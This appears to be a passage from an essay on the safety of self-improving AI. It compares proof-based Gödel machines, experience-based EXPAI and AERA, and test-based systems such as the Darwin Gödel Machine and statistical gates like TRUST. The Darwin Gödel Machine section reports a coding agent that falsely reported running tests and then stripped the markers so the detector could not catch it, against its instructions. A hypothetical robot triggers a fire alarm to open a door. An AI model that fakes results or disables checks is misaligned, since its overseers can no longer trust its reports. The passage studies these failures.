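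A Gödel machine that doesn't rewrite itself keeps running as a Gödel machine, which creates a further difficulty. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, and anything follows from inconsistent axioms. It therefore cannot rule out that, if left unchanged, it would find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that it should switch to the best possible policy. This means it cannot prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the rewrite be no worse, does not help, because few rewrites are as good as the best possible policy.

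This argument does not rule out every rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the solver starts with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, while the axioms imply that pressing a lever repeatedly brings the maximum possible reward. Each cycle of delay loses reward that no later policy can recover, so the machine can prove that it should switch without assuming anything about its own consistency. But the designers have again supplied most of the solution, because the axioms nearly contain it.

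Designers cannot solve the problem by adding the missing axiom, that whatever the system proves is true, because the system would then be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how such a system could fail with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have proof that someone will press it later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent waits. Each later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

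The simplest workaround is a ladder of formal systems. It starts with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each higher system adds the axiom that the one below proves only truths. A machine on the seventh rung can trust a successor on the sixth, so it can justify seven rewrites before it reaches the bottom. Fallenstein found a better arrangement, an infinite sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next. This trust covers only statements that a program can check one time step at a time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". If the machine gives less weight to distant rewards and can compute the quantities involved, it can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

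The word "necessarily" in the 2016 paper is therefore too strong for proof-based agents in general, and the paper does mention that researchers were working on solutions. The word may still be right for Gödel machines. When Fallenstein and Soares tried to extend their result to these machines, they ran into the difficulty about consistency, and they called a fully satisfying solution an open problem. Replacing proof with probability does not remove the trouble either. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements, and it was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

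Amin's interpreter also uses levels. A program can change the rules for accepting rewrites at one level, but only with a proof that satisfies the rules of the level above. Amin lists the proof theory of this repeated reflection as an open question.

### Whether people do any better

Schmidhuber generally replied to worries about hard proofs, unprovable improvements and worlds that no program can compute by saying that humans face the same limits. People do face them when they try to prove something, but an engineer can adopt merge sort without a proof, by testing it on a few thousand past orders, installing it, and keeping the old routine in case something goes wrong.

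A Gödel machine can also run experiments. Schmidhuber notes that it might prove that changing its solver to carry out an experiment has positive expected utility, even if the results turn out to be useless. But an engineer can start a trial on a hunch, while the machine, unless its initial solver already runs such trials, must first prove that the trial is worth the time. That requires suitable axioms and a proof search short enough to be practical.

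## Testing changes by experience instead of proof

Steunebrink and colleagues wanted machines to improve themselves by trial, as engineers do, making many small changes and keeping or reversing them based on experience. They called such systems experience-based AI, or EXPAI. The idea predates their 2016 paper. According to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Thórisson and his colleague Eric Nivel had already insisted that programs should reprogram themselves by experiment, because proofs of correctness are intractable.

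### Granules, drives and the controller

An EXPAI system stores its knowledge in granules, small units that all have the same form. A granule can be used forwards to make a prediction, for instance that pushing a certain door will open it. It can also be used backwards to turn a goal, such as opening the door, into a subgoal, such as pushing it. The designers supply a small starting set of granules, called the seed, and the system then learns by adding and deleting whole granules.

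A goal describes a state of the world, perhaps only vaguely, and a constraint describes a state that the system must avoid. Goals set by people are called drives, and goals generated by granules are called subgoals. The drives and constraints make up the requirements, which people can revise while the system runs. The design forbids the system from rewriting the routines that generate its subgoals, because these revisions would be pointless if it could. A system with constraints also needs a drive, which it cannot delete, to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, because otherwise it could avoid detecting violations by not observing the world.

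The controller links goals to knowledge by running granules backwards from the current goals until it reaches a subgoal that is a command to a motor or other device, which it then executes. Every goal has a value, which depends on the requirements, and a confidence, which depends on the granules behind it. When computing time is short, the controller ignores goals with low value or low confidence. Before committing to a subgoal, the system must simulate its effects and check them against the requirements. The controller follows a fixed procedure and does not learn.

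### The life of a granule

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine, and its seed contains the granule about pushing doors. One evening it pushes the pharmacy door and the door stays shut. Because the prediction failed, the system searches its recent inputs for an explanation. It finds that a red lamp beside the door was lit and that it was after six o'clock. The system adds two granules, one predicting that pushing fails when the red lamp is lit and the other that pushing fails after six.

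Both granules start with very low confidence, so the controller lets them make predictions but not set subgoals. Over the next 40 pushes, the lamp granule is right 39 times and the clock granule 22 times. As the lamp granule's confidence rises with its success rate, the controller starts to use that granule's subgoals, such as waiting for the lamp to go out. When memory runs short, the system deletes the clock granule, which never affected the robot's behavior.

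If the robot learns similar granules for other doors, the system may compress them into one granule about red lamps, or compile a reliable group of them into machine code. The robot also pursues goals that arise from curiosity. When no delivery is due, it might push the door at noon while the lamp is red to find out which explanation is correct. It runs such experiments only if they do not conflict with the goals people have set.

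### The eight-step argument

Steunebrink and colleagues argue in eight steps that such a system improves itself recursively without searching for proofs.

1. The world has regularities that the system can exploit, and it is "not too deceptive and adversarial", especially while a teacher protects the system early on.
2. Granules are small, uniform and hierarchical, and they fully determine behaviour.
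3. The system learns by adding, deleting and compressing granules.
4. Curiosity gives it goals of its own.
5. From 2 and 3, learning amounts to comprehensive self-modification.
6. From 1 and 4, the system continually gathers good experience.
7. From 5 and 6, it improves itself.
8. Since it runs continuously and always applies its best current knowledge to both kinds of goal, it improves itself recursively.

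The first step is an assumption about the world, much like the axioms the same authors criticise, but far weaker. A machine that runs for a lifetime will eventually meet people who want to fool it. Anyone who knows how granules gain confidence could behave predictably for a thousand encounters and cheat on the next.

Step 5 holds only for the system's knowledge. The controller and the routines that generate subgoals stay fixed, and nothing in the argument lets the system rewrite its learning processes. A Gödel machine may rewrite all of these. Step 7 needs the further premise that the learning processes turn good experience into better granules more often than into worse ones. This is plausible, but deletion in particular can go wrong. AERA, the architecture cited as a proof of concept, can free memory by removing the least recently used knowledge, which might include knowledge that is rarely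 needed but vital, such as what to do in a fire.

Step 8 is the weakest. The paper defines recursive self-improvement as using current know-how to make increasingly better changes, and running continuously does not guarantee that. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar criterion to Yudkowsky, that the system's capacity to improve must grow, not just its performance on tasks. EXPAI could produce such growth, since a robot that has learned to open doors can explore more rooms and gather more varied experience to learn from. But the gains could still shrink. Suppose one system gains 10 points on some test in its first year, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, never gaining more than 20 in total, while another gains 10, then 11, then 12.1. Both satisfy all eight steps, and only measurements over time could show which kind an EXPAI system is.

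### Whether small changes are safe

The authors consider new granules safe without proof because they are small, start with low confidence and record patterns the system has observed. Suppose the hospital robot sees every door unlock each time the alarm sounds during several fire drills. A granule that records this pattern meets all three conditions and predicts perfectly. Once its confidence is high, the controller can run it backwards and set off the fire alarm to open the pharmacy door.

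Steunebrink and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem. They distinguish changes that preserve existing knowledge from changes that don't lead to forbidden acts. The period of low confidence mainly protects that knowledge. Preventing the false alarm depends on whether the designers included a suitable constraint and whether the robot's simulation detects the violation.

A trial period also reveals little about rare failures. A granule that is wrong once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. If the error gives a patient the wrong medicine, the system can't undo it by deleting the granule.

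Proof could help here. The controller never changes, so designers could try to verify it formally once, even though they cannot verify every granule the system will learn. This fits the authors' view that proof and experience are complementary.

### Teaching, testing and the grant

Steunebrink and colleagues do not think any argument made in advance can establish that such a machine is trustworthy. They propose alternating teaching with exams, and call their planned method Test Theory. Each test has a task, an agent, some pressure, a stakeholder who judges the result, and consequences. The stakeholder may deploy the agent, teach it more, scrap it, or realise the requirements were wrong and revise them.

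The tests are meant to measure understanding. An agent that fully understands tables can make them, destroy them, use them as usual and find new uses for them. It would explain, when shown a picture of an upturned table, that the object could serve as a table if someone turned it over. It might also work out that it can climb on a table to reach something high.

Testers apply pressure by giving the agent a task it can barely complete without breaking a constraint, either one specific to the test or a permanent one such as not harming people. They might give the hospital robot an urgent delivery, a locked door and a working fire alarm. They would start where failure would do little harm, then add noise or reduce computing time and watch how performance declines. An agent that understands its situation should report falling confidence before it fails.

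But an EXPAI agent keeps learning after its exam, so the deployed agent gradually becomes different from the one that passed. The tests are also meant to take place before the agent can deceive, but the proposal does not explain how testers would recognise that point.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $196,650 for this work. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reports that donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the grant programme. Steunebrink's laboratory, IDSIA in Switzerland, was to deliver a method for controlling how EXPAI systems grow. He told the institute that he and his colleagues were working out what to teach agents, in what order, and how to test what the agents had understood. This would require extensive in-person work with each machine. By October 2016,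 they had also drawn up requirements for teaching an agent ethical values but had not published them.

No finished Test Theory appears to have followed. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) describes the closest successor, Holon, but does not use the name EXPAI or report experiments. Holon also repairs its model of the world when a prediction fails. But it reasons about its own representations with methods from software verification, and its designers want it to preserve safety properties when it combines components. This brings back some of the formal reasoning that EXPAI had moved away from.

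### What AERA learned

The 2016 paper has no experiments of its own, so the evidence for EXPAI comes from AERA. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA's architecture and two tests of it. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber co-wrote this report, which already objects that proof search takes too much computation. It appeared only two months after Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was hedging.

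The AERA system watched two people hold an interview through avatars in a virtual room. It received data on their movements and intonation, along with the output of a speech recogniser. Its seed contained categories for its inputs, basic commands such as grabbing an object, and a few goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which in practice meant getting a "thank you" or a new question.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move cubes and spheres around a table. After watching for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, the system could play either role. The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar in the seed. The system watched for about 20 hours and 8,000 turns. It learned to form sentences, take turns, answer appropriately and pick up an object while calling it "this". When an interviewee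 deliberately talked for too long, it interrupted to keep the interview within its time limit, although it had never seen that situation.

Nivel and colleagues inspected videos of the system's conversations and found no errors in either experiment. They also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method that finds events recurring in the same order with similar timing. The patterns in the system's conversations were very similar to those in conversations between humans, though somewhat simpler. T-patterns measure order and timing, so the judgement that the answers made sense depends on the team's own inspection. In the first experiment, the people on screen were two of the system's developers. In the second, the system talked to a person it had already watched. The team had reason to expect it to cope with strangers but did not test this.

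The experiments show that a system can learn a fairly complex task by adding small models and testing them against experience, but they do not demonstrate recursive improvement. AERA can model how it usually reaches its goals and use these models to manage its computing resources, but the team did not use this function in the demonstration. Neither experiment measured whether learning one task helped the system learn the next one faster.

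### The Darwin Gödel Machine

More recent systems that use tests instead of proof do not appear to derive from EXPAI. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the best known of them in a line of work inspired by the Gödel machine. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also draws on Darwinian evolution and research into open-ended search.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" drops the proof requirement on the grounds that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even a change that looks useful, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, may help in one setting and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the underlying language model was trained.

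The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model that stays fixed. In each iteration, a second model reads the log of a failed task and suggests one improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new version joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. To choose the next parent, the system gives each agent in the archive a weight:

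weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 50% and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. The system is designed this way because a poor version may lead to a good one. In the best agent's lineage, two agents scored lower than their parents.

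Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of issues solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini solving the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the SWE-bench run ended at 23.0%.

Another comparison, relevant to whether improvement compounds, had the original agent make all the changes, so better agents never modified themselves. The score still reached 39.0%, so about 63% of the gain did not depend on the modifier improving. The other 11 points suggest that better coding agents are also better at modifying agents, but the two runs had the same number of iterations and different budgets. The full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the restricted one cost about $10,000.

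The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained little more than one point when the team replaced o3-mini with either Claude model.

Zhang and colleagues also found a case of cheating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run, so they set the system the goal of stopping this. Their scoring code inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and checked for copies of those markers in the model's ordinary text. After two modifications, one agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. The false reports continued, but the scoring code could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The team had hidden the detection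 code from the agents, and found that cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues, whose group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia includes Schmidhuber, found that better coders are often not better at improving themselves. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

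Suppose agent A solves 45% of tasks and its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. B is the better choice for further modification because its descendants perform better. These averages are unreliable when an agent has few descendants, so the system uses Thompson sampling, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes. For each clade (an agent and its descendants), it draws a random success rate from the range that the results so far make plausible, then expands the clade with the highest draw. Clades with little data have wide ranges, so they still have a chance of being expanded.

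This is closer than a benchmark score to the target theorem, in which a rewrite's value also depends on everything that follows from it. But a Gödel machine would have to derive that value, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the descendants produced so far. The theorem connecting the two designs assumes access to the true value.

### Statistical tests in place of proof

A higher score on a few dozen tasks may be luck. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often this happens. Their agents revised their own reasoning methods, memory and workflows for 30 rounds, on three benchmarks with two language models. When a greedy gate accepted every change that raised the score on validation tasks, on average 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less exposed to this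 problem because its archive keeps the older agents.

The Statistical Gödel Machines of Wu and colleagues limit the risk of accepting even one bad change over an entire run. When Gao and colleagues tested two versions, one accepted no changes and the other accepted three across all its runs. Such a system mostly stays unchanged, like a Gödel machine that never proves a target theorem.

Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. It works like a series of bets against the new version being at least 10 points worse than the current one. The stake starts at 1, grows when the new version does better on a task, and shrinks when it does worse. If the new version is at least 10 points worse, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

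With the team's settings and an even split of the error budget, the threshold in the first round is 100. If the gate bets half its stake each time, the stake is multiplied by 1.61 when only the new version solves a task and halved when only the old version does. A tie multiplies it by 1.06, because a tie is also evidence against a 10-point loss. A new version could therefore pass by tying 86 times in a row, without any improvement.

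The formal guarantee is therefore only that, in expectation, at most 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. It also assumes a limit on how much reusing the same validation tasks inflates new versions' scores, and the team cannot yet estimate that limit from data. In the experiments, TRUST did much better than its guarantee, and only 2.78% of accepted changes were not improvements. Its average final gain was 24.8 points, compared with about 23.6 for the greedy gate. The two differed more in stability, with an average worst decline of 0.05 points under TRUST and 5 under the greedy gate.

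### What each gate lets through

In the earlier example, the customers' software discards fast replies. A Gödel machine with incomplete axioms could still install merge sort, and its design does not require it to check afterwards whether the reward arrived. An EXPAI system would predict a reward for its first fast reply, receive none, and lower its confidence in the new routine within a few orders. It would be more likely to keep a faulty routine if the routine mishandled only one order in 10,000 or caused harm the system could not sense.

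A benchmark that times the sorting of past orders would favour merge sort in every run, because the lost replies do not affect the score. Statistical tests do not help with this kind of mistake. The agent that removed the markers did not get its perfect score by luck, so more trials would only have confirmed that score. Benchmarks can also miss whether a system that has changed itself can still generalise from what it learns, which *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines.

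The gates also differ in how many good changes they reject. A Gödel machine rejects every improvement it cannot prove. TRUST rejected between 79% and 89% of the real improvements its agents proposed, depending on the benchmark and model. EXPAI can try many granules at once because an untested one has little influence. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any agent that still works, but it must build and test a complete agent to evaluate each change.
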